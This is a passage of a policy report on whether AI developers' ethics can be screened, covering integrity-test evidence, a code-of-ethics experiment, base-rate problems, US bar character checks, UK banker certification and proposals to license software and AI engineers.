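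*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), the journal version, also reports the best-known result, a corrected correlation of 0.41 between applicants' scores and supervisors' later ratings of their job performance. Those ratings measure how well people worked, not how ethically they behaved. For misconduct and other disruptive behaviour, the average correlation was 0.47, but many of the studies included in that average relied on test-takers' own confessions, often given at the same time as the test. Studies based on confessions averaged 0.58, and those based on outside evidence, such as company records, averaged 0.32.

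The most relevant studies for an employer are those that test job applicants and then track the behaviour of the people hired. In such studies with outside evidence, overt tests had a correlation of 0.39 with disruptive behaviour in general, which includes lateness and absence as well as theft. The correlation for personality-based tests was 0.29. For theft alone, the correlation for overt tests was only 0.13. Ones and colleagues point out that many thefts go undetected, which would lower the figure, but they calculate that even if theft records were very unreliable, the true correlation would be only about 0.20.

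The tests predicted theft less well than they predicted disruptive behaviour in general. This is discouraging for testing AI developers, because the conduct people worry about most, such as concealing a dangerous result, is, like theft, specific and easy to hide.

Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, repeated the analysis with stricter rules for including studies. They worried that earlier reviews had relied too heavily on unpublished data from companies that sell the tests. Across 104 studies, integrity test scores had a corrected correlation of 0.15 with job performance and 0.32 with misconduct. The correlation with misconduct was 0.42 in studies that used self-reports, 0.15 in those that used employee records and 0.11 in those that used reports by other people. The correlation with job performance was 0.27 in studies written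 by test publishers and 0.12 in all others.

Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012), in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, replied that the new analysis covered only part of the evidence, included scales that were not integrity tests, and applied statistical corrections poorly. They also argued that the gap between publishers' results and others' need not indicate bias. This argument has some merit, since a publisher might, for instance, run better studies or choose jobs that suit its test.

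But their own earlier work does not resolve this worry. Of their 665 correlations, 418 came from unpublished material, much of which test publishers and authors had supplied. They reported that published and unpublished results were almost identical, but publishers also write published studies, so this comparison does not test whether publishers' results are inflated.

The two sides agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both found that the tests have some predictive value and that correlations were much higher when people reported on themselves. Assuming that scores and conduct both follow a bell curve, even a correlation of 0.39, the most favourable realistic figure for misconduct, would mean that an applicant in the better half on the test has only about a 63 per cent chance of being in the better half for conduct.

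### Faking

A developer who wants a job has a good reason to give the answers the examiner prefers. In the early 1980s, the psychologist Nicholas Emler and colleagues had students complete the DIT as themselves and then again as someone with different politics would. Right-wing and moderate students got higher P-scores when they answered as a left-wing radical. They could apparently recognize principled arguments, but ranked other considerations higher when answering for themselves. Emler's group took this as evidence that the test partly measures political identity. For an employer, the bigger worry is that applicants can raise their scores without changing their views.

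In an earlier experiment, which Colin McGeorge reported in 1975, people who tried to make their moral reasoning look as good as possible did not raise their DIT scores, though people who tried to look bad lowered theirs. The result is compatible with Emler's if most people already believe their own ranking is the best one and need a hint about what the scorers reward. Emler's students got that hint when they were told to answer as a radical. If AI companies made the DIT a condition of employment, applicants could get the same hint from a preparation course.

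Integrity tests seem even easier to fake, since "I have never stolen from an employer" is obviously the better answer. Yet Ones and colleagues found useful correlations even among job applicants, who had a strong incentive to lie, and concluded that faking does not destroy the tests' value. The correlation with misconduct was higher for high-complexity jobs (0.68) than for medium (0.40) or low (0.43), although the researchers had expected the tests to work less well in complex jobs, partly because people in those jobs might be better at faking. That finding is based on only 21 correlations, and the researchers admit that their explanation for it is speculative.

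Applicants in the same data seem to hold back. The corrected correlation between scores on overt tests and self-admitted misconduct was 0.99 for existing employees and 0.46 for applicants. Ones and colleagues suggest that employees are more willing to confess. Most of the evidence also comes from shops and other service businesses, where applicants probably didn't spend weeks preparing for the test. AI developers competing for very well-paid jobs might, and some could ask a chatbot to coach them.

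### Reading a code of ethics

Developers could also behave better if someone told them what good conduct required. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) intends its code of ethics to guide decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it does. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience.

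Each participant imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told about half of them that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the ACM code was the backbone, and gave them a short version and a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 vignettes in random order and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

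The researchers drew seven of the vignettes from questions about ethics that programmers had posted on Stack Exchange, and adapted the other four from an older experiment on corporate codes. The seven covered topics such as collecting users' data, code quality, honesty to customers and whether to report a problem.

Two of the 11 vignettes resembled well-known scandals. One was based on the dispute over an engineer who took self-driving car code home from Waymo before joining a rival. The developer in it could download data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office. The other resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly when it detected an official test.

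McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the code on any vignette, for students or for professionals. In the Waymo case, 27 of the 29 students who saw the code chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who did not see it. Nearly all the students made the right choice without the code, so it had little room to improve their answers.

In the Volkswagen case, 42 of the 105 professionals said they would build the software that cheated the emissions test, so there was plenty of room for the code of ethics to improve the answers. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 21 (43 per cent) said they would build the software, compared with 21 (38 per cent) in the control group.

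The experiment was too small to show that codes are useless. With about 50 professionals in each group, the two groups' answers to an evenly split vignette would have to differ by about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant, and the researchers' correction for testing so many vignettes raised that threshold further. On one question about intellectual property, 71 per cent of professionals who saw the code chose a particular option, compared with 50 per cent of those who did not, and even that difference was not significant.

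The control group had also just read that the company cared about ethics. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding a code to such a statement, which may be smaller than the effect of a code when the company has said nothing about ethics. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, though people who admit that they would cheat an emissions test are presumably not much influenced by a wish to look good.

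Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment. McNamara and colleagues list earlier studies in other fields. Several found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two found no significant effect. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, use the ACM result to argue that AI developers need legal regulation as well as guidelines. They may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for this because it compared having a code with having none and did not test an enforced code.

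One accidental finding is more encouraging. When the researchers asked students whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of those 19 had agreed to build the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The students who knew the story may also have followed the news more or cared more about ethics, or differed in some other way. Still, McNamara and colleagues suggest that teaching developers about real scandals might influence them more than giving them a list of principles, and this would be inexpensive to test.

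### Screening a thousand developers

Suppose an AI company or a licensing board wanted to use a test score to keep dangerous people out. In this invented example, 20 of 1,000 developers would commit serious misconduct. The test catches 70 per cent of them and wrongly flags 20 per cent of everyone else.

| | Would commit serious misconduct | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 196 | 210 |
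| Passed | 6 | 784 | 790 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 14 of the 210 flagged developers, or about 7 per cent, are true cases. A board that barred everyone on the list would exclude 14 people who would not have committed serious misconduct for each one who would, and it would still license six people who went on to commit it.

The trouble is mainly that misconduct is rare. Innocent developers so outnumber guilty ones that even a modest error rate produces far more false positives than true ones. For at least half of the flagged developers to be true cases, the test could wrongly flag no more than 14 of the 980 innocent people, an error rate of about 1.4 per cent.

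This imaginary test predicts misconduct about as well as real integrity tests do. The correlation between being on the list and committing misconduct is 0.17, and Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between integrity tests and employee records, although correlations for rare and common behaviour aren't strictly comparable. The example assumes that nobody fakes their answers. If half of the 14 true cases learned to pass, the board would catch only seven, and the share of true cases on its list of 203 would fall to about 3 per cent.

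The same arithmetic was central to the debate over integrity tests. *“Integrity testing” for personnel selection* argues that, even on generous assumptions, the tests label too many honest applicants as potential thieves. OTA had raised a similar concern, and Jones, Arnold and Harris (1990), in *Integrity Testing*, attacked OTA's paper as misleading.

Ones and colleagues have a better reply, which is that the objection assumes the employer would otherwise hire everyone. An employer with more applicants than jobs has to reject people somehow, and any test that predicts conduct at all will do this better than chance. If a company has 790 jobs for the 1,000 developers and picks at random, it will hire about 16 people who go on to commit serious misconduct and turn away about 206 who would not. With the test, it makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, hiring six and turning away 196.

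The reply works for hiring but not for licensing. A licensing board has no fixed number of places to fill, so it could have let all 196 innocent developers work. Refusing them a licence would also shut them out of the profession, while a rejected job applicant can apply to another company. A board should therefore have evidence about a person's own conduct before barring them, and a questionnaire score doesn't provide it.

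A weak predictor can still be useful when a wrong result does little harm. A university can use the DIT to see whether an ethics course changed how its students reason on average, without acting on any individual's score. A board could also set a minimum standard by testing whether developers know particular rules, such as the duty to disclose a system's limits. Like a driving theory test, this would check what people know without predicting who will break the rules. Even the flagged list could be useful if it led only to closer supervision. A company could have a second person review the release decisions of all 210 developers, which would take up some of their time but would not put any of them out of a job.

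## Character checks on lawyers and bankers

American lawyers and British bankers have to satisfy an examiner about their character. The evidence is mainly their past conduct, which is what a board would want to see before barring an AI developer. Lawyers usually go through the check once, before they start work, while many bankers repeat it every year.

### How a US state checks a lawyer's character

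Every US jurisdiction investigates the character of people who apply to practise law, according to the National Conference of Bar Examiners, or NCBE (2026), which gathers evidence for some of them. The details of this "character and fitness" review vary, but it usually has five steps:

1. Towards the end of law school, the applicant fills in a long questionnaire. *The Other Bar Hurdle* lists arrests, convictions, speeding tickets, bankruptcies, court judgments and dismissals among the things they must reveal. In Colorado, the form is a sworn statement, as the Colorado Supreme Court's *Character and Fitness FAQs* explain.
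2. Investigators check the answers. The Bar Examiner's *NCBE's Character and Fitness Investigation Services* describes inquiries about criminal charges, jobs, degrees, professional licences, finances and references. Pennsylvania may also contact medical providers and the police, according to the Pennsylvania Board of Law Examiners' *Character and Fitness Overview*.
3. The state's bar examiners, working under its courts, read the file for anything that counts against the applicant. If NCBE did the investigation, it reports what it found but makes no recommendation, according to NCBE's *Sample Character Report Application* (2026).
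4. Evidence of cheating, crime, misconduct at work or neglected debts can lead to a hearing.
5. The examiners decide whether the applicant's present character is good enough. They consider how serious and recent any misconduct was, and whether the applicant has reformed.

Applicants to the bar have to prove good character, and in Michigan the proof must be "clear and convincing". Almost all of them succeed. *The Folly of Expecting Evil* (Levin, 2015) reports that Connecticut refused an estimated one or two people a year, about 0.14 per cent of applicants, and that some other states refused between 0.18 and 1 per cent. A refusal may not be final. Of the 47 people Ohio turned away between 1993 and 2005, only 12 could never reapply.

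Applicants often fail for hiding something rather than for the thing they hid. This makes some sense, because an examiner can't see how someone will treat clients in ten years' time but can check whether they told the truth on the form. Levin cites research on police recruits which found that those who later faced discipline had more often left things out or been inconsistent when describing their past.

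### A vague standard

NCBE defines good character only indirectly, by referring to a record that "justifies the trust of clients, adversaries, courts and others", which leaves much of the judgment to the examiner.

The best-known study of how examiners used this freedom is the legal scholar Deborah Rhode's *Moral Character as a Professional Credential* (1985). One local committee in Michigan refused to certify an applicant who had broken a fishing licence law ten years earlier. At about the same time, the state's central board admitted people with convictions for child molestation and for conspiring to bomb a public building.

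Rhode also argued that the review comes too early, before applicants have faced the pressures of legal practice. The lawyers who get into trouble are most often middle-aged men, many with depression, a drinking problem or a family or financial crisis that began years after they qualified. She argued that the review also comes too late, because applicants have already spent three years and a lot of money on law school, which makes examiners reluctant to turn them away.

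A vague standard also leaves room for prejudice. According to Levin, character checks became more systematic as immigrants and their sons sought to become lawyers. Examiners later refused some suspected communists and conscientious objectors, and scrutinised applicants more closely if they were gay or lived with a partner outside marriage. Langford warns that insular committees may still discriminate against groups that society ostracises. Even a neutral question can have unequal effects, because people whom the police stop more often will have more arrests and traffic offences to declare.

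Asking about money in a character check can count hardship against an applicant. In 2011, Ohio's highest court upheld the rejection of a bar application from Hassan Jonathan Griffin, a law graduate who owed $170,000 in student loans and $16,500 in consumer debt. He had made no payments on his student loans since graduating, according to *Law Student Debt + Public Interest Career = Character and Fitness Fail*. Examiners have some reason to ask about debt because lawyers often handle clients' money, but most of Griffin's debt came from paying to become a lawyer.

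The review is also intrusive. The Bar Examiner advises applicants to warn their employers and creditors that NCBE may contact them. Some states have asked about any psychological diagnosis or treatment over a long period, and critics say this discourages students from getting help. NCBE revised its standard form in April 2026 after a four-year review. Stearns and Jaffe, two law academics who had campaigned for years to change the process, call the revision significant in *Free (to Seek Help) at Last* and say that about half of US jurisdictions use the form.

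Hard cases show why states keep the review anyway. Arizona's highest court refused to admit James Hamm to the bar. He had murdered two students in 1974 and went to law school after prison. According to the ABA Journal's *Lines in the Sand*, the court required an "extraordinary" showing of good character, which Hamm had not made, but it did not say that a murderer could never qualify.

Illinois refused a law licence to the white supremacist Matthew Hale, who later received a 40-year sentence for soliciting the murder of a federal judge. His crime doesn't show that the examiners had foresight, because they had refused him largely for his racist views and his commitment to inciting hatred. And as Levin notes, nobody can know whether he would have taken the same path if Illinois had let him practise.

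### Whether the files predict misconduct

States ran these reviews for most of a century before anyone rigorously tested whether they could identify bad lawyers. *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry* (Levin, Zozula and Siegelman, 2015) checked the application files of lawyers admitted in Connecticut between 1989 and 1992 against their disciplinary records up to 2009. The state had disciplined 152 of the 6,159 lawyers. The researchers found files for 145 of them and compared these with the files of 1,198 randomly chosen lawyers with clean records.

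The two groups had given noticeably different answers:

| In the application file | Later disciplined | Never disciplined |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| Suspended driving licence | 13.1% | 5.4% |
| Overdue credit accounts | 23.8% | 7.2% |
| Psychological diagnosis or treatment | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| Law school ranked in the bottom half | 59% | 36.8% |

The researchers then built a statistical model from all the information in the files and used it to estimate each lawyer's chance of discipline. The estimate was above 50 per cent for only two of the 145 disciplined lawyers, and for none of those who had not been disciplined.

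Only about one lawyer in 40 gets into trouble, so a 50 per cent cut-off is demanding. A lower one would have caught more of these lawyers, but also many more innocent people. If Connecticut had refused everyone with overdue credit accounts, and if the percentages in the table hold for all 6,159 lawyers, it would have kept out about 36 people who were later disciplined and about 433 who were not. Only 8 per cent of those refused would have been later disciplined, much like the 7 per cent in the invented example of screening 1,000 developers. *A Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data and Subsequent Lawyer Discipline*, an earlier report on the same research, points out that even a factor that doubles a lawyer's risk raises it only to about 5 per cent.

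Some of the differences may have little to do with character. Lawyers who work alone or in small firms receive over 90 per cent of all discipline, though they make up less than half of the profession. They often lack office support, and their clients have few other ways to complain. A student from a poorer family is more likely to have debts, to attend a lower-ranked law school and to end up in a small firm. Overdue bills could therefore predict the size of a lawyer's future firm as much as the lawyer's honesty.

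The study has weaknesses. Disciplinary records miss a lot of misconduct, such as padded bills, and the files were incomplete. No lawyer's file, disciplined or not, recorded a punishment for academic cheating, yet 45 per cent of law students in a 2006 study admitted cheating in the previous year. Levin heard a former law school dean say that he had never reported a student's cheating to the bar. Better records might predict more. But Connecticut refused so few applicants that the study largely avoids the usual problem of not knowing how rejected people would have behaved.

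Much of the other evidence is weaker. A Minnesota study of 52 disciplined lawyers found that applicants with problems in their past were four times as likely to commit misconduct, though one of its researchers later said it was not done scientifically. The Florida bar admitted some people on conditions, mostly because of mental health or substance abuse problems. Of the 44 admitted this way in 1998 and 1999, ten later faced discipline. That is a very high rate, but the bar was watching them closely and punished some for breaking the conditions, for example by missing a drug test.

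The best evidence for using records comes from medicine. Papadakis and colleagues, whose work Levin describes, compared the medical school records of 235 doctors whom state boards had disciplined with those of a control group. Discipline was strongly associated with unprofessional behaviour that supervisors had recorded when the doctors were students. In a separate study, trainee doctors with poor ratings for professionalism or low certification exam scores were nearly twice as likely as usual to be disciplined later, although most never were.

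Defenders of character checks can reasonably say that such records are better evidence than a test of opinion. A job applicant can learn which considerations score well on the Defining Issues Test, but can't influence a report that a supervisor wrote three years ago. The applicant can also dispute a record, for instance by showing that they paid a debt. Still, the records in the Connecticut files predicted very little. Records seem to help when they show how someone behaved while doing similar work.

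### Bankers in Britain

The British system collects that sort of record throughout a banker's career. After the LIBOR scandal, in which bankers rigged a benchmark interest rate, a parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which took effect in banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms.

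The regime deals with the problem of many hands by settling in advance who is responsible for what. Before someone becomes, say, a bank's chief executive or head of risk, a regulator has to approve them. The two regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England. The bank submits a statement of the person's responsibilities. If the bank later breaks a rule in that person's area, the regulator can penalise them for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament first intended managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but the government dropped the idea before the regime began, so the regulator has to prove misconduct.

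Below this level, the regulator sets the standard but leaves employers to assess each person. At least once a year, employers must certify that staff are "fit and proper" if they work in jobs where they could do significant harm. These jobs include advising on mortgages and, more relevantly for AI, approving the deployment of trading algorithms.

The standard has three parts: honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. Under the FCA's handbook, firms assessing the first part should consider matters such as convictions, findings in civil cases, past dismissals and whether the person has been candid with regulators. A new employer must also ask for references covering the previous six years. Former employers have to disclose disciplinary action for breaches of the regulators' conduct rules, so a new employer may learn of a banker's record even if the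 banker left before the annual check.

It is hard to tell how much the regime has changed conduct. In a PRA evaluation published in 2020, most of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour, but they were commenting on their own staff to their regulator. A better test would compare misconduct at banks with misconduct at insurers, to which the regime was extended more than two years later, though other reforms in the same period would make the result harder to interpret.

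Regulators have penalised few senior managers under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a colleague, but he kept his job. In 2025 a tribunal upheld an FCA ban on him because he had acted without integrity over a letter that misled the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. Both matters arose after regulators had approved him, so the approval check could not have caught either.

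The case of Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, may be more instructive for AI developers. In 2018 the bank moved its customer records to a new computer system, and many people could not get into their accounts. The PRA fined Abarca £81,620 in 2023 because he had not done enough to make sure the supplier was ready. It had to show only that this part of the work was his responsibility and that he had not taken reasonable steps, not that he was dishonest or a bad person.

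The government now considers the regime too burdensome. In July 2025, the Treasury proposed reducing the number of senior roles that need advance approval and removing the certification rules from legislation so that regulators could replace them with more flexible ones. But the FCA announced that it would extend its conduct rules from September 2026 to cover serious bullying and harassment at financial firms other than banks.

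Since 2015, all bank employees in the Netherlands have had to take an oath to act with integrity and to weigh the interests of customers and society. The oath comes with a code of conduct, and a disciplinary body can fine people who break the code or ban them from banking for up to three years. In the ACM experiment, a code of ethics with no enforcement had no detectable effect on software developers, so the disciplinary body may well matter more than the oath.

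### Who should do the checking

A profession understands its own work, but it also has a reputation and a monopoly to protect. Critics suspect that the bar's review does more to make lawyers look trustworthy than to protect clients. State courts supervise the process, which limits this conflict of interest. However, their examiners mostly see applicants' lives before they practice law.

A government regulator is more independent of the employer and can stop an appointment, but it doesn't see candidates at work and has time to examine only a few of them. That is a good reason for British regulators to concentrate on senior managers.

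An employer sees far more, including who ignored a warning and who falsified a result, but has reasons to use the information selectively. It may certify a valuable trader it should dismiss, or find that someone who embarrassed it is no longer "fit and proper". If an AI company had to certify its developers every year, a developer who reported a safety problem to a regulator would depend on that same company for a certificate, and later for a job reference. The developers Griffin interviewed already feared reprisals from their employers. Any such scheme would need an outside appeal and a right for developers to see what the company had written about them.

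### What AI developers lack

Parts of both systems could work at AI companies without much change. A company could write down who is responsible for deciding whether to release a model, who can halt a training run and who classifies incidents. A regulator could approve the few people in the most powerful posts. Former employers could give references about findings of misconduct, with a time limit like Britain's six years, and developers could make sworn disclosures about matters relevant to the job. None of this requires asking about a person's debts, therapy or politics.

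Other parts of these checks depend on agreed duties or rules. Lawyers owe duties to their clients and to the court, and regulators have written conduct rules for bankers. AI developers have no agreed duty that a board could enforce, so an examiner would have to fall back on something like "good character", which the bar's history shows is open to prejudice. A duty to report known dangers accurately would be a narrower and fairer standard to start with.

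AI developers also have no register. A state keeps a register of its lawyers and can take away their right to practise, as licensing boards can with engineers. An AI company that dismisses a developer for hiding test results has no register to remove them from, and another company can hire them without learning what they did.

The most serious gap is the lack of a disciplinary record. Without one, a character check on developers would have to rely on convictions, credit reports and the other material that worked so poorly in Connecticut. It would also be impossible to find out whether the check worked. Levin, Zozula and Siegelman could test the bar's review only because the state had kept both the application files and a list of the lawyers it later disciplined. Rhode asked whether the money bars spend on predicting misconduct would do more good if spent on detecting and punishing it. For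 AI developers, it probably would, because a body that investigated complaints and published its findings would also create the records that any later character check would need.

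## Licensing software engineers and AI engineers

A licence would give AI developers the register and disciplinary record they lack. American states have licensed civil and electrical engineers for about a century, and Texas extended its system to software engineers in 1998. A national exam followed in 2013, but the examiners withdrew it because so few people took it.

### From Texas to a national exam

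Since 1937, Texas had required a licence to use "engineer" as a professional title. According to Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, the state's engineering board voted in June 1998 to add software engineering to its list of specialities. A bill in the 1999 legislative session would have halted the licensing, at least temporarily, and allowed company titles such as "Microsoft Certified System Engineer".

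There was no standard exam in software engineering, so the board relied on applicants' records. *You need a license to touch that (revised 18 years on)*, a post on the blog of the software company Black Marble, lists the requirements as nine references and 16 years of engineering experience. Twelve years were enough with an accredited degree, and six with a doctorate. In 2006 the board began requiring every applicant to take an exam. That effectively closed the route for software engineers, according to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the exams that state boards use.

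The Texas board and several engineering societies then persuaded NCEES to create a software exam. Ten state boards wrote letters of support, and in a survey by the IEEE Computer Society, a professional body, two-thirds of software engineers in industry favoured an exam.

Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton (2012), in *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure*, explain how NCEES and its advisers chose the content. They asked software professionals what an engineer with four to six years' experience needs to know to protect the public's health, safety and welfare. The survey reached 4,386 working email addresses and produced 323 completed replies. A committee then divided 80 questions among nine areas:

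| Area | Questions |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 14 |
| Safety, security and privacy | 12 |
| Design | 11 |
| Testing | 10 |
| Construction | 9 |
| Maintenance | 6 |
| Configuration management | 6 |
| Engineering processes | 6 |
| Quality assurance | 6 |

None of the areas was called ethics. The closest was safety, security and privacy, which made up 15 per cent of the questions, although the survey's respondents had suggested about 10 per cent on average.

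Ethics did appear by name in an earlier exam, the Fundamentals of Engineering, which candidates normally had to pass first. It was one of 13 subjects in the morning session, alongside chemistry and thermodynamics. All the questions were multiple choice, because NCEES had stopped using questions that needed a marker's judgement after candidates challenged their marks in court, so each needed one demonstrably right answer. Such a question can test whether an engineer knows a rule, but not how the engineer would choose between two definitions of fairness when experts disagree. Applicants also needed evidence of good moral character, as lawyers do.

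Laplante, who chaired the committee that wrote the first software exam, reported in Communications of the ACM that twelve people took it in April 2013 and six passed. By early 2018, after five annual sittings, NCEES had counted only 81 candidates in total. Its rules require a review of any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings, and it decided to end this one after April 2019. In April 2017, 15 people took the software engineering exam for the first time, compared with 37 for agricultural and biological engineering and 317 for chemical engineering, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers' *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

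Software engineers can still qualify through the exam in computer engineering. Aaron Collins, an engineering dean who recommends this route, lists topics such as operating systems, processor design and computer security. Nothing on his list concerns training an AI model. NCEES's *Principles and Practice of Engineering Examination* (2025) describes the current version as a closed-book exam of 85 questions.

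### Why the ACM opposed licensing

The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society began working together in 1993 to turn software engineering into a profession. They wrote a code of ethics and began to set out what a software engineer should know. When Texas asked them to help design a licensing exam, the ACM's governing council objected. It declared in May 1999 that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. In June 2000 the ACM left the joint committee, which it thought had become too closely tied to licensing.

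The ACM explained in Communications of the ACM that it was concerned the public would take a state licence as an assurance that the holder could build dependable systems. It believed that software engineers did not yet know enough for anyone to give that assurance. It had no objection to certificates of competence or to software engineering becoming a profession.

In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Communications of the ACM), John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who led an ACM task force on safety-critical software, gave further reasons, some of them practical. The Fundamentals exam covered subjects that most computer scientists never study, and NCEES typically took three years to update an exam. An engineer might need a licence in every state where the employer had an office. It was also unclear who would count as a software engineer, since a safety-critical system involves testers,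 managers and people who write requirements as well as programmers.

The task force's more serious objection was that licensing would miss the people it was meant for, because nearly every state exempted engineers employed by a company. When it investigated in 2001, about 40 per cent of civil engineers had a licence but only 10 per cent of electrical engineers did. Almost everyone who wrote software for aircraft or medical devices worked for a company, so the law would apply to few of them. Most states also licensed people only as a "Professional Engineer" and left them to decide which work they were competent to do. The task force preferred a mixture of other measures, including government regulation and independent inspection of products.

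Laplante had also opposed licensing as late as 2005. He changed his mind partly after reading a history of medical licensing, which was also contentious at first. He reported that 40 states now required a licence for certain software engineers and that, according to an NCEES study, few states exempted many categories of engineer. But he expected only a very small percentage of software professionals would ever need a licence, so he and the task force did not differ much on how many people the law would affect.

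### Low demand and the case for a licence

NCEES withdrew the exam because hardly anyone took it, so the withdrawal is not evidence of whether licensing works. Most software engineers had no reason to take the exam. They could do the same job without a licence, and to get one they first had to pass the Fundamentals exam, which was partly about fluid mechanics. Tim Miller, who ran NCEES's exams, told NSPE that it was hard to attract candidates if state boards weren't regulating software engineering. He also doubted that people who had not taken the Fundamentals exam would go on to the professional one. Two-thirds support in a survey was a poor forecast of demand because respondents could favour an exam without committing to take it.

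The ACM was right about the practical obstacles. Its other claim, that licensing would not protect the public, remains untested. Testing it would require comparing failures in software approved by licensed and unlicensed engineers doing similar work, and 81 candidates were far too few for that.

A voluntary licence for AI developers would probably be as unpopular as the one for software engineers unless employers or customers demanded it. Even if the software licence had become popular, holding one would have been little evidence of a person's ethics.

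### A compulsory licence for AI engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposes a much more ambitious scheme, which would make it illegal to build commercial AI products without a licence. Congress would create a federal board of practitioners and members of the public to define AI engineering and set the conditions for entry. Applicants would need standardised training and proof of competence. Sharma also wants AI degrees to include compulsory courses on the technology's risks, since very few now require courses in safety, security or ethics.

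Her scheme examines engineers' ethics mainly after they are licensed. Colleagues or members of the public could complain about an engineer, and the board would investigate and send serious cases to a tribunal. The tribunal would judge the engineer's conduct against a written rule, and could issue a reprimand or a fine, restrict the engineer to certain kinds of work, or revoke the licence.

Sharma opens with the rush to build medical AI during the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of tools for diagnosing patients or predicting how ill they would become, some in less than a month. A review of 62 such models found none fit for clinical use, and another found basic errors in their training and testing. Licensed engineers who sold such tools to hospitals would risk losing their livelihood.

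Sharma addresses the problem of many hands with a precedent from construction. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. An engineer argued that someone else on the project was responsible for the fatal design change. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee rejected this and held that the engineer whose seal approves a final design is responsible for all of its structural elements. Sharma would likewise hold the person who approved an AI product responsible for everything from the choice of data to the safety tests.

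The approving engineer would carry a heavy burden if hundreds of people made the earlier decisions. Britain judges senior bankers by whether they took reasonable steps, which seems fairer to someone who was misled. The engineer would also need access to the test records and enough time to read them.

The proposal would also change who can be sued. American courts have refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers, partly because they don't belong to a licensed profession. Knight and Leveson counted the risk of such claims as a reason not to license software engineers. They warned that engineers might have to buy expensive insurance, and that juries and insurers could end up deciding what good engineering was. Sharma wants the liability because it would give engineers a duty to people harmed by their systems as well as to their employers. She expects employers to pay for the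 insurance, as hospitals do for doctors.

She also thinks Knight and Leveson's fear of juries is exaggerated. In a malpractice case, the court asks whether the defendant did what competent members of the profession customarily do, and it relies on experts to say what that is. An engineer who followed a respected minority view would be safe.

A serious drawback of this protection is that a jury in a malpractice case has to defer to the industry's custom, while in an ordinary negligence case it can decide that the whole industry has been careless. If most AI engineers released systems after a week of safety testing, an engineer who did the same could use that custom as a defence. Sharma answers that the board would set demanding standards, but the public would then depend heavily on who sat on it.

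### Research and open-source work

Sharma would exempt academic research and open-source work, in which people publish software for others to use and change. She compares AI researchers to doctors who study new treatments in a laboratory without practising medicine. The comparison is reasonable for a university but harder to apply to an AI company, where an experiment can become a product.

Suppose a company trains a model for six months, uses it internally for another three and then puts it on sale. If the licence applied only to preparing the model for sale, unlicensed people could choose its data and training objective, and a licensed engineer would approve their work near the end. Most of the work on the most capable systems would then need no licence. If the licence instead applied to all work on a model that later became a product, it would cover nearly all of that work, but nobody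 would know at the start which experiments needed a licensed engineer. Neither reading would cover a model that the company never sold.

Sharma seems to prefer the wider reading. She writes that AI engineering must include training models, but leaves the board to decide whether it also includes collecting the data or testing the models. It would still be hard to say whether some important decisions count as AI engineering, such as whether to investigate the odd network traffic at OpenAI.

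The open-source exemption is also unclear. In one of Sharma's examples, the profession bans the open release of highly capable models, and engineers at Meta can then refuse an order to release one. That ban would achieve nothing if all open-source work were exempt. She presumably means to exempt volunteers rather than a company's salaried staff, but the law would have to be written to make that distinction.

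In the Law Gazette, a British magazine for solicitors, the barrister Jacob Turner and the AI policy specialist Tristan Goodman propose a better definition of who should be regulated. They would include anyone who develops AI systems "in the course of business", which they define as being paid for it. This would cover a salaried researcher at an AI company, even a non-profit one, whether or not the work led to a product. The definition follows British financial regulation, which applies to people based on what they do rather than their job titles. It could cover too many people, since it would apply to a junior employee building a spam filter as well as to the head of a major laboratory. Turner and Goodman describe professional rules as only part of the answer, and would also regulate companies and the technology itself.

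### Registration and a responsible engineer

BCS (the British Computer Society), a professional body, has asked for licences or registration several times. After the Post Office scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters using evidence from a faulty accounting system, BCS called for a licence for everyone in a high-stakes AI role. UKAuthority reports that BCS also wanted safe channels for whistleblowers, and Futurescot reports that it wanted chief executives and directors to share accountability for decisions about AI. These additions matter because senior people at the Post Office knew that the system had severe problems, and a licence for programmers would not have made them admit it.

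BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) focuses on the public sector. It recommends requiring people in government technology jobs, including those at contractors, to register and follow a code of conduct, starting with lead and senior staff. It also recommends a public register for high-impact roles, such as building systems that decide who gets an essential service. The government could do much of this through its own hiring and contracts. Unlike the American exam, registration would then give people access to work they wanted.

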